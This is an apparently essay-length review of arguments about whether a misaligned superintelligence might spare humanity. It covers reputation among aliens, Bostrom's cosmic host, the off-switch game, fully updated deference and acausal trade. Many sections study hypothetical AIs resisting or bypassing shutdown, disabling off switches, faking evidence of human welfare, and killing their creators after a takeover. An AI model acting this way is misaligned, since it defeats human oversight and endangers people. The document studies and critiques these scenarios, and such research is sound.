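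### Sparing one's creators

A policy of "preserve progenitors" would also give the AI a reason to keep humans themselves alive. The argument for it assumes that the AI can't rule out meeting other powerful civilisations and doesn't know how they think. Those civilisations will want to know how the AI is likely to treat them, and its treatment of its own creators, who were at its mercy, is some of the best evidence they could have. If it killed its creators, others may conclude that it is a ruthless maximiser and refuse to form alliances or share resources with it. An alien AI that stayed loyal to its own makers might even punish it. Keeping humans alive takes few resources and guards against these risks, but the AI loses that option once it has killed them.

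An AI that considers only the effects of its actions will accept the argument only as long as it expects its treatment of humans to affect how others treat it. If many AIs reasoned this way and met often enough, sparing their creators could become a norm, with penalties for breaking it. Another form of the argument relies on correlations between the choices of similar AIs, so it doesn't require anyone to observe what the AI does.

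The hedge takes so few resources that it would not work well as a signal. A signal is convincing when those who lack the quality it indicates would lose too much by sending it. The maker of unreliable cars, for example, can't afford to offer a ten-year guarantee. Suppose a good reputation would be worth a thousandth of an AI's resources. A ruthless AI and a kind one would both give up a billionth to get it, so the aliens couldn't tell which kind they had met.

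The argument's author recognises the difficulty and compares such an AI to a philanthropist who gives away a tiny part of a fortune to look good. The author proposes greater generosity, because letting humans flourish on a large scale would send a stronger signal. But a ruthless AI could make the same gift whenever it valued the resulting reputation more than what it gave up. The gift would reliably show only that the AI plans ahead and can restrain itself when doing so benefits it. That might satisfy neighbours who only want a trading partner.

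Humans could try to strengthen the incentive themselves. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes sending a radio message into space, which no AI could overtake once it had left. Humans would ask the recipients to treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well, and would promise to do the same for AIs built by aliens. The message would also end up in AI training data, so a future superintelligence would know about it.

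Promising to punish misaligned AIs is riskier. A commenter on a similar proposal, *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI*, calls punishing every misaligned AI a hawk strategy, which works only if the other side backs down. An alien paperclip maximiser might also make threats, such as threatening to torture humans unless it gets more paperclips.

Aliens also might not care who created whom. Humans who met an alien species and its rebellious machines would probably side with whichever had behaved better, and human fiction often portrays servants as right to overthrow abusive masters. Even aliens who sympathised with humanity might not think it worth a war.

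### Bostrom's cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) considers whether the norms on which "preserve progenitors" depends might already exist. Bostrom's "cosmic host" is the being or group of beings whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. It might consist of civilisations the size of galaxies, other superintelligences, simulators or a god. If its members share norms, as countries share the Geneva Conventions, a newcomer would have prudent reasons to respect them, because the host could affect what happens to it. Bostrom therefore thinks humans should try to build an AI that becomes a good cosmic citizen, cooperative and modest in its demands.

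He thinks the host would probably find a quarrelsome AI undesirable, and an AI that had killed its makers might look quarrelsome. But he doesn't list sparing one's creators among the norms, and he warns people against caring only about the welfare of their own species. He suggests that the host may care more about how well a new AI cooperates than about its goals. An AI could cooperate well with its equals while treating humans as humans treat honey bees. Australia, for example, trades with Japan despite objecting to its whaling.

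Bostrom also relies on ideas that don't help an AI predict the effects of its actions. He thinks a host probably exists partly because the universe may be infinite, but an AI will never meet most of the inhabitants of an infinite universe. He says only that the part humans can currently observe might contain other civilisations, and that this is "arguably not even likely". Hanson and colleagues expect far more of them. Their model therefore gives an AI concerned with the effects of its actions much more reason to fear meeting another civilisation than Bostrom's host does, though Bostrom says more about why that civilisation might have standards.

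*What can we say about the cosmic host* criticises the idea for depending on assumptions about what drives advanced AIs, whether aliens expand, and whether very different minds end up thinking alike. It also asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable, since people can claim that a norm nobody has seen favours almost anything.

### Fakes, threats and open minds

"Preserve progenitors" names fake evidence as one of the weaker points in the argument. Distant observers would find it hard to tell whether humans were doing well, and a friend of the author's imagined people with altered brains made to smile for the cameras. If a fake takes few enough resources, the AI might kill everyone and invent the evidence. Other AIs, expecting this, might not bother to ask for any. "Preserve progenitors" replies that an AI that really had kept its creators would want to make this easy to check, and might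 invite observers or build lasting records.

Hanson's dates make the problem worse. The visitors might not arrive for hundreds of millions of years, and by his paper's figures Earth will stay habitable for complex life for only about another 1.1 billion years. An AI could kill everyone now, keep the scans, and grow a new population when it saw visitors coming. The visitors could learn from a message sent beforehand that humans had existed, but not what had happened to them since.

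Humans might also be dangerous to keep. They could build the rival AI that Soares warns of or, as the argument's author points out, side with an alien civilisation when it arrived. The author accepts that the policy looks much worse to an AI that takes such threats seriously. As Shulman argued, a secure superintelligence could guard against them using very few of its resources. But the danger is greatest before it is secure, when humans might still switch it off. Aliens are hundreds of millions of years away at that point, so a faint worry about the distant future is unlikely to decide what the AI does.

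Yudkowsky and Soares think powerful AIs may not need to judge each other by reputation. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted. If an alien could read the AI's plans, it would learn little more from what happened to humanity.

The reply is that opening one's mind to a stranger is dangerous, because the stranger may be more advanced and may exploit what it finds or misrepresent its own mind. The commenter on *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI* raises a similar doubt by imagining computers that run one program until an alien scanner comes near and then switch to another. A long record of restraint is at least visible from outside, but an alien that doesn't trust a mind it has read has little reason to trust the sight of a planet full of happy people.

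Some aliens might prefer an AI that had killed its makers, perhaps because they killed their own or see mercy as weakness. Bostrom describes a less brutal version, in which most civilisations lose control of their AIs and most of those AIs end up with the same goal. A host made up of such AIs might hope that humans would lose control too, since that would produce another AI with their goal. "Preserve progenitors" considers a similar worry about simulators and answers that an AI that can't tell which conduct will be rewarded should avoid the irreversible option. That seems reasonable for aliens too, since an AI that spares humans can still kill them if it discovers that the aliens admire ruthlessness, but it would only be a good reason to wait, not to keep humans permanently.

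### What kind of survival

"Preserve progenitors" doesn't specify how the progenitors should live. It could mean a flourishing human civilisation with real independence, or people kept at bare subsistence with no say in anything while the AI spreads through the galaxies. The author admits this and says the argument offers "a conditional and temporary reprieve". On moral views that give most weight to preventing suffering, a very long and miserable captivity could be worse than quick extinction.

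What the AI provides would depend on what its observers could check and what they cared about. If they counted only living bodies, it would have no reason to give people more than food and air. Greenblatt notes that an AI only slightly motivated to keep humans alive could boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter.

In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such hopes to those of a man about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save him and leave him merely paralysed from the neck down, but Yudkowsky and Soares would still shout at the man not to drink it. Soares allows that humans might get something, and could end up in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid that the AI has turned into a computer.

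## Would uncertainty about its own goals make it value humans?

Humans are the best available evidence about what humans want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes building machines that need this evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he gives three principles for such a machine. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out unsure what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

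The machine's final goal would be for humans to get what they want. It would also value humans instrumentally, as sources of information about what they want. Russell's hope of keeping control depends largely on this instrumental value, because a machine with something to learn from people has a reason to let them correct it.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people switching it off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal would change this.

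In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how good a certain action would be for her. She does know, though she can't write down all her preferences in advance. The robot moves first, and has three options:

- act at once, without giving her a say
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- tell her the plan and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off

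Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. If the robot waits for her decision, she will allow the action only if it is good for her.

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits. Having the human there is worth 3.2 to it (6 − 2.8), which is the expected harm she prevents (0.4 × 8).

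Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version. If *U* is the action's worth to the human, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

min{ P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0] },

where P stands for a probability and E for an average. In the example, this is the smaller of 6 and 3.2. With a human who always chooses correctly, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

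The off switch helps the robot only because the human's decision depends on what is good for her. If lightning switched the robot off at random 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, less than the 2.8 the robot would expect from acting at once.

As the robot becomes surer of the answer, it gains less by asking.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for the human | Human's worth to the robot |
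|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Her opinion also becomes useless to the robot if it learns that the action is bad, since it would then switch itself off without her help. The robot would still want what is good for her.

Real people also make mistakes. If the human chose wrongly at a fixed rate, the robot in the example would stop waiting for her once her error rate passed about 35%. A robot that was already 99% sure would stop once her error rate passed 0.8%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A superintelligence might see adults similarly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of robot beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on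 just five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Designers could try to keep the robot permanently unsure, but extra uncertainty makes it less helpful as well as easier to correct. The loss in helpfulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

### Learning everything, then ceasing to defer

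The robot in the game can learn the answer only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. If the human in the example errs 5% of the time, waiting for her is worth 5.54. If the robot could find the answer itself by giving up 0.1, it would get 5.9, so it would do better to bypass her.

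*Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection, which Yudkowsky has defended against Russell. An AI has "fully updated" when it has learned all it can from the evidence. If an AI can work out its goal by observing humans, its best plan is to do so and then pursue the goal directly. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still unsure of its goal, so that it can act on what it learns.

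This would do no harm if the AI learned the right goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic example of what could happen if it didn't. An AI's makers have got it to care about humans' favourite colour but nothing else humans want. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in that colour, and its best guess is blue. The humans try to switch it off, pointing out that they are sure to use plenty of the right colour if it leaves the universe to them. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, and when they say red, it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

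Making the AI believe that it can't learn which goal is right by watching people wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then also learn nothing from seeing them reach for the off switch. An AI that thinks it can never resolve its doubts will act on the average of the remaining possible goals, much like a machine with a fixed goal. *Problem of fully updated deference* suggests that the AI would instead need the odder belief that its own reasoning about its goal will go wrong however much evidence it collects, and that humans would do better.

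Russell replies that the AI in the story is certain people want paperclips, which could happen only if its makers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. If it started with a broader set of possibilities, it would act cautiously, ask permission and gradually learn what people want. Even if it never learned this perfectly, people who got 99.9% of what a perfect AI would give them would probably be far better off than they would be on their own. He also treats "keep watching" as an action like any other. If watching uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, the AI can't be sure that people will allow it, so it has a reason to ask.

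Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would leave the AI's average guess far from human values. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes that the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

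Human behaviour is poor evidence in some ways, which helps Yudkowsky's case. The same essay's author spent a day writing and rewriting it, and asks whether an AI would infer a preference for deleting articles while frowning at a keyboard. Even perfectly rational behaviour can be ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an observed action may leave an AI short of certainty about a person's goal when the action also serves another goal. For example, someone who wants tea and someone who wants coffee may both start by filling the kettle. If an AI gives tea a probability *b*, and there are *k* equally good first steps towards tea, all of them among *m* equally good first steps towards coffee, then seeing one of the shared steps raises the probability of tea to

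*bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)*k*).

If *b* is one half, *k* is 1 and *m* is 2, the result is two thirds. If filling the kettle is the only good first step towards either drink, the probability stays at one half no matter how many times the AI watches people do it.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proposes a remedy in which the human chooses actions that teach the AI, and the AI interprets them as lessons. For example, the tea drinker could get out the teapot first. This gives the AI a reason to prefer a living teacher to recordings of past behaviour, but only until it has learned the lesson.

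### Uncertain about the wrong things

Russell's reply works only if the possibilities the AI starts with include something close to the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programmer makes a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the mathematical framework behind the off-switch game.

In Carey's example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value the risky action has. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the AI's code makes it value the bad outcome at +54. The faulty AI is still uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

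The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Even if every other case were worth the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6. Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty AI treats the order as evidence about whether its plan is worth 2 or 54 and continues with the plan.

If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty AI might find a way around the switch. Rewarding the AI heavily for shutting down would make even an AI with no fault shut down and do nothing useful.

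Carey doubts that any AI could be uncertain about everything that might matter, since no computer can reason about every possible world and goal. Programmers will have to use shortcuts, any of which could contain a mistake. He would rather depend on a small, verified piece of code that shuts the AI down on command than on a flawless description of everything humans might want. His worry seems sound, because the proof that the AI will let people switch it off assumes they have made no mistakes, and mistakes are when they most need an off switch.

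### Petersen's argument from vague goals

Russell's machine has to learn its goal because its makers designed it that way. Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that any superintelligence with a reasonably complex goal would also have to learn it, and that this could make it ethical. Even "make paperclips" is underspecified. A programmer would have to say whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips with no paper left to hold. If paperclips must have some chance of being useful, turning all the people into paperclips would defeat the goal, because nobody would be left to use them.

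Petersen argues that an agent can learn which final goals are better by using coherence, meaning how well its aims and beliefs fit together. This is a reply to the objection that an agent can't learn a final goal, because any standard it used to compare goals would seem to be its real final goal. People often start with a vague aim such as happiness and work out what it involves as they go. Dickens's Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer more than money, seems to have improved his goals rather than just swapped them.

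Coherence alone won't make a machine kind. Petersen accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible, so he adds a claim about identity, beginning with the idea that a coherent agent cooperates with its future self. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman, Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there.

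Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so Petersen sees no sharp line between an AI's future self and its descendants. An AI expects its successors to carry on its aims, and he thinks that by the same reasoning it will see itself as carrying on the aims of its makers. If they told it to make paperclips, it will work out why they wanted them and make useful ones. If its maker was a mad scientist seeking revenge on a former boss, the AI will see that the scientist also inherited aims from other people. It will eventually try to fit everyone's goals together, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

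The step from successors back to makers is the hardest to accept. An agent wants its successors to share its aims because they will then do what it wants now. It has no similar reason to adopt its makers' aims, unless it already treats those aims as a guide to its own. For example, people know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, and many use contraception anyway.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If someone specified a paperclip's alloy, shape and size exactly, the AI might have nothing left to learn about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

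### Could it think better of its goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon challenge the standard case for AI risk in a way that doesn't depend on goals being vague. They argue that its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The premise that humans would lose control assumes general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, including reconsidering goals. The orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching goals one already has. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense but say that together they don't make a valid argument. An AI with only instrumental intelligence might be like today's Go programs, which have no information about anything beyond the board.

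Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. According to the standard argument, it would realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing everyone is bad.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that intelligence also keeps a mind from believing false things. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone is not bad as long as the number of wins stays the same, so an intelligent AI would not believe that it is. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments" or "reduces the world's pleasure", the AI can recognize that killing everyone is bad without caring.

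Häggström expects an AI to judge any new goal by its current one, as Yudkowsky's Gandhi did with the pill, and so almost never to switch. He makes an exception for bribes and threats. Suppose a stronger AI offers a paperclip maximiser 10¹⁷ paperclips, a heap as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, to start caring about ecosystems instead, and threatens to smash it and destroy paperclips if it refuses. The maximiser would agree because switching goals would lead to more paperclips.

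Häggström seems right that being able to reflect on its goals doesn't give an AI a reason to change them. But the AI he describes knows exactly what its goals are, while the AIs that Russell and Petersen describe are still learning theirs. He says that humans don't know their own goals this well and try out different ones until one feels right. An AI as unsure as humans are might do the same, since it would have no settled goal by which to reject the alternatives. This might or might not make it kinder.

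He also says that his own reply would fail only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them, and any mind that knew them had to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and is sceptical of it. Even if it held, humans might not survive. If the true morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have a strong reason to turn human brains into some more efficient source of pleasure. Häggström recalls that Bostrom proposed a compromise for a case in which people could still choose the AI's values. It would keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and use almost everything else to produce pleasure.

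### Would reflection lead everyone to the same values?

Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an AI that revises its goals as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis holds, but in only one place if the Tall Order holds. There might instead be several places where it could settle, in which case people would need to start the AI near a good one.

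In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that even humans would all come to share the same values. People today agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any aim. As technology lets people pursue more exactly what they value, they may have less in common. Someone who cares only about pleasure might want a life of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which would look poor to someone who cares about satisfying preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people to walkers who set out from one spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may not be after a hundred miles.

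If there is an objective morality, they expect most people to find it strange, so people might learn it and not act on it, or might avoid learning it. If there isn't one, they see little reason for different starting points and ways of reflecting to lead to the same result. For example, two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure could still disagree about which experiences were best.

An AI's starting values might be much further from any human's than humans' values are from one another's. But human survival is an easier target than the one Moorhouse and MacAskill consider, a future at least half as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve. People with very different ideals can agree that killing everyone is wrong, and an AI could reach that conclusion without agreeing with them about much else.

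Past moral progress is limited evidence that uncertainty about its own goals would make a superintelligence value humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people have often won better treatment by protesting, going on strike and building movements. Chickens can't do any of this, and humans might not be able to do it against a superintelligence either.

Some readers of the essay replied that, after reflection, they would expect to want other people's wishes to be met, especially those of people now similar to them. A note in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes the essay, compares these readers to a six-year-old who is sure he and a classmate will be best friends forever. An AI that started out friendly and then rewrote itself into a superintelligence would probably change much more than the six-year-old.

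## Does reasoning about who one might have been protect the weak?

An AI that knows exactly what it wants, and knows it is stronger than everyone around it, could still have a reason to spare the weak if it chose the way it would have wanted to choose before it knew it was strong. People make a similar argument when they remind rich people that they could have been born poor. That reminder works on humans mostly by stirring sympathy, so an AI without sympathy would instead need the kind of updateless reasoning that favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

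### Paying after losing the toss

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov imagines a perfectly honest predictor, Omega, that tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the player for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She will never meet Omega again, and paying now brings her nothing.

Before the toss, her two policies looked like this:

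- Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: $0

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, she should refuse to pay under both causal and evidential decision theory. Paying can't cause a good outcome, and because she already knows how the coin fell, it can't be evidence of one either. Under updateless decision theory, she should pay. A causal decision theorist who heard about the game in advance would gladly have signed a contract forcing herself to pay, but Nesov rules this out by having the player learn of the game only after the toss.

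A symmetrical version makes paying look more sensible. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid on the other result. People who always pay are certain to gain $9,900, and people who refuse get nothing.

One commenter on Nesov's post gives a more everyday example. Two lottery tickets remain at $100 each, and one will win $10,000. Your friend Bob buys one for you while you are out, and it loses. Some readers felt they would owe Bob the $100. Others pointed out that paying Bob, unlike paying Omega, also keeps a friend.

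Another commenter invents a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If *p* is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying is the better policy only when $4,950 × (1 − *p*) is more than $10,000 × *p*, which requires *p* to be below about 33%. An updateless agent is therefore generous only to the extent that it expects predictors to reward generosity, and it would be ruthless if it expected them to reward ruthlessness.

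### From coins to power

In *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander replaces Omega with a poor man who speaks to a rich one. The poor man says he resolved, before God decided which of them would be rich, to give charity if he were the rich one, provided the other man would have done the same. Alexander thinks anyone who pays Omega might pay the poor man too. But he notes that the poor man probably can't predict the rich man's thoughts, and may have made his resolution only after finding out that he was poor. Alexander published the essay on April Fools' Day, partly so he could say he was joking.

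The same reasoning applies to strength. Suppose an agent has an even chance of turning out strong or weak. A strong agent gets 100 if it takes everything and 99 if it spares the weak agent. The weak agent gets 10 if spared and 0 otherwise.

- The strong take everything: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50
- The strong spare the weak: 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 10 = 54.5

An agent that doesn't yet know its strength prefers the second policy. But once it learns that it is strong, it loses 1 and gains nothing by sparing the weak.

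Philosophers have long used ignorance of this kind to work out what is fair. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies who had an equal chance of becoming any person in the society she chose, with that person's tastes. He argued that she would choose the society with the highest average welfare. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their class, talents or what they want out of life. He thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off rather than gamble on their own position.

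An AI behind either veil would probably treat humans well. Under Harsanyi's rule, if it counted as one individual among eight billion, it would almost certainly turn out to be human. Under Rawls's rule, it would give priority to whoever was worst off, and after an AI takeover that would be humans. But Rawls meant his theory for people of roughly similar powers, none of whom could dominate the rest.

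Omega's game hides much less from the player. A paperclip maximiser in that game doesn't know how the coin will fall, but it knows that it wants paperclips. If it imagines having been weak, it imagines a weak paperclip maximiser, and it favours a policy under which strong agents leave weak paperclip maximisers alone. Humans would gain from this only if the strong agents spared the maximiser on condition that it spared creatures like humans.

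The computer scientist Gary Drescher tried to derive ethics from choices of this sort in his book *Good and Real* (2006). He argues that a choice can be a means to something it doesn't cause, as taking one box in Newcomb's problem is a means to getting the million. In the same sense, helping a stranger may be a means to getting help from people who reason the same way, and Drescher uses this to argue for something close to the Golden Rule. One reader objects that such a link seems to be either a cause or a mere correlation, and that Drescher doesn't show why it should be anything in between. The step from the predictor to the stranger also looks weak, because the predictor filled the box based on what she foresaw, and the stranger may not have foreseen anything.

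### When humans win in one world and lose in another

An AI and humans could both gain by agreeing in advance to share resources, even if neither cared about the other. This can work if humans value each extra galaxy less than the one before, while the AI values every galaxy equally.

Suppose a coin decides whether humans or a paperclip maximiser will control all the resources within reach. The AI's satisfaction is its share of them. Human satisfaction is the square root of the human share, so a quarter of everything is half as good as the whole. Under the deal, humans give the AI 10% if they win, and the AI leaves them 5% if it wins.

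| | Humans' average satisfaction | AI's average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Winner keeps everything | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Winner shares | 0.5 × √0.9 + 0.5 × √0.05 ≈ 0.59 | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.525 |

Humans and the AI both do better with the deal. If humans also wanted every galaxy equally, each side would insist on receiving more than it gave, and they could never agree.

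The AI can gain from such a deal even if humans are unlikely to win. If they have only one chance in a hundred, the AI gains as long as they promise to give it, if they win, more than 99 times what it leaves them if it wins. To get a billionth of everything, humans would have to promise about a ten-millionth, which they would hardly miss.

Soares doubts that humans have diminishing returns on this scale. He guesses that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, since people can enjoy themselves more together than apart. A commenter finds this absurd. She would prefer a guaranteed paradise for 100 million people, including her loved ones, to a gamble with a 99% chance of extinction, whatever the other 1% offered. Another commenter replies that good lives matter even if she never meets the people living them. That seems right, but the deal only requires people to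 give up some distant galaxies to make extinction less likely, and most people would still do that.

Soares also points out that humans who won wouldn't know which AI would have beaten them. It might have wanted paperclips, or giant gold obelisks. This uncertainty doesn't change whether the trade is worthwhile for each AI, because if a thousand goals are equally likely, each AI gets a thousandth of what humans give but also had only a thousandth of the chance of having to leave humans anything. In practice, though, humans would have to work out what all these AIs wanted and which of them would have kept the bargain. Soares allows that if this took few enough resources, humans might get an asteroid in a lot of places.

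An AI that has won, and thinks the other outcome never happened, needs updateless reasoning to keep its side of the bargain. It might not need such reasoning if both outcomes are real. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some chance events turn out every possible way in different branches of reality, so there could be a branch in which humans won and are deciding how many paperclips to make.

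### Oesterheld's large universe

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) applies this idea to everyone in a universe so large that most of its inhabitants can never meet. It begins with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each get a letter asking them to answer "C" or "D". Anyone who answers C gives each of the others $2, and anyone who answers D gets $5. If all answer D, they get $5 each, and if all answer C, they get $38 each.

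A player makes $5 more by choosing D, whatever the others do. But if he thinks as they do, his choosing C is evidence that they will choose C as well. If his choosing C makes each of the 19 others more likely to choose it by *r*, he expects 19 × $2 × *r* = $38*r* more from them, so C is better for him once *r* is above 5/38, or about 13%. With a million players, *r* would only have to be above about 2.5 in a million.

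A vast universe would contain many players. In Oesterheld's example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where hardly any is left. She can do 1 unit more good by her own values, or 100 units by the values of distant strangers who care about art, science and happy societies. Elsewhere, an art lover may live in a world full of interesting things, with a lot of misery that she could easily relieve. If the two think alike, both do better by their own values when each helps the other's cause. Oesterheld concludes that everyone who reasons this way should pursue the same weighted mixture of all their values.

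Oesterheld argues that we should benefit fellow cooperators who can do nothing for us, because others who can benefit us, but whom we can't benefit, may think like us. A superintelligence could therefore have a reason to help the weak even though they can't return the favour.

Even if a paperclip maximiser cooperated like this, it might not save the people on Earth. The distant strangers may want happy civilisations in general, and Soares argues that these are easiest to create in universes where a friendly AI is already in charge. A sensible exchange would let each universe specialise in what is easiest to make there, so the paperclip maximiser's universe, which includes Earth, would make paperclips. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on this kind of cooperation, the topic is not currently one of the institute's research priorities.

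### The chain of stronger agents

Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a chain of superintelligences. A newly built AI, billions of years ago, realises that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in the universe, and that any older one could crush it. It simulates the oldest one to negotiate a surrender. The simulated elder replies that it too expected to find a stronger one when it was new. They agree that the stronger of any two superintelligences will protect the weaker one's values, as long as this isn't too inconvenient. None of them can be sure of being the strongest, so they all have a reason to spare weaker ones.

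If sparing the weak loses an AI very little, it doesn't take much to make this work. Suppose it loses a billionth of its resources. The AI sees a 1% chance that something stronger exists, which will either take everything or leave it half. Sparing the weak is worthwhile if doing so makes the stronger agent's mercy more likely by at least

10⁻⁹ / (0.01 × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in five million. But an AI would find it hard to tell a correlation that small from no correlation, or from a negative one.

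A reader of the story notes that a paperclip maximiser that values each additional paperclip equally has much less reason to compromise, because it prefers a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a certain half. This matters a lot between nearly equal rivals but less for sparing humans, because leaving humans a billionth of the universe gives up far less than leaving half to a rival.

A bigger problem is that the chain may stop before it reaches humans. An AI's treatment of humans is evidence about how a stronger agent will treat the AI only if both agents see the two cases as alike. Another reader suggests a different rule, under which AIs make peace with each other and conquer any civilisation that hasn't built one yet. He compares this to companies colluding to control a market. The rule would protect every superintelligence but not humans. Oesterheld's argument has a similar limit,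 since he holds that an agent benefits only from helping other cooperators of the same kind. A sceptic in another discussion of such alliances asked whether humans trade reliably with mosquitoes or buffalo.

The story's answer is that the elder threatens to destroy any AI that would not have spared the civilisation that was going to build the elder. Readers objected that by the time an AI can carry out this threat, it already exists, so it would gain nothing by doing so. Wolfgang Schwarz, the referee who criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory* of where reasoning like the elder's can lead. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and used the same theory. If the theory advised against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist. The theory therefore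 tells him to have children, even though he has already been born and having them will make him miserable.

Even if the elder's threat worked, it would protect civilisations because they might build a superintelligence. After a takeover on Earth, humans would already have built theirs. They might build another, but that possibility also gives the AI in charge a reason to get rid of them.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that even superintelligences would be closely correlated with one another. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model a problem, which evidence they notice and how they approximate the ideal calculation. How widely an agent sees itself as correlated with others may also be a free design choice. One AI might consider itself correlated with anything that reasons even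 remotely as it does, and another only with near-perfect copies of itself, and neither would have a reason to change.

### Can humans make their choice depend on the AI's?

Soares thinks that people who hope for mercy from agents that use updateless or functional decision theory have mistaken these agents for friendly ones. Such agents cooperate when it gets them more of what they want. If a box's contents don't depend on any prediction, such an agent takes both boxes. It defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing whatever the agent does. The agent might cooperate with the rock if most of the other players it expected to meet would punish it for defecting against rocks, but Soares doesn't think the universe is full of such players.

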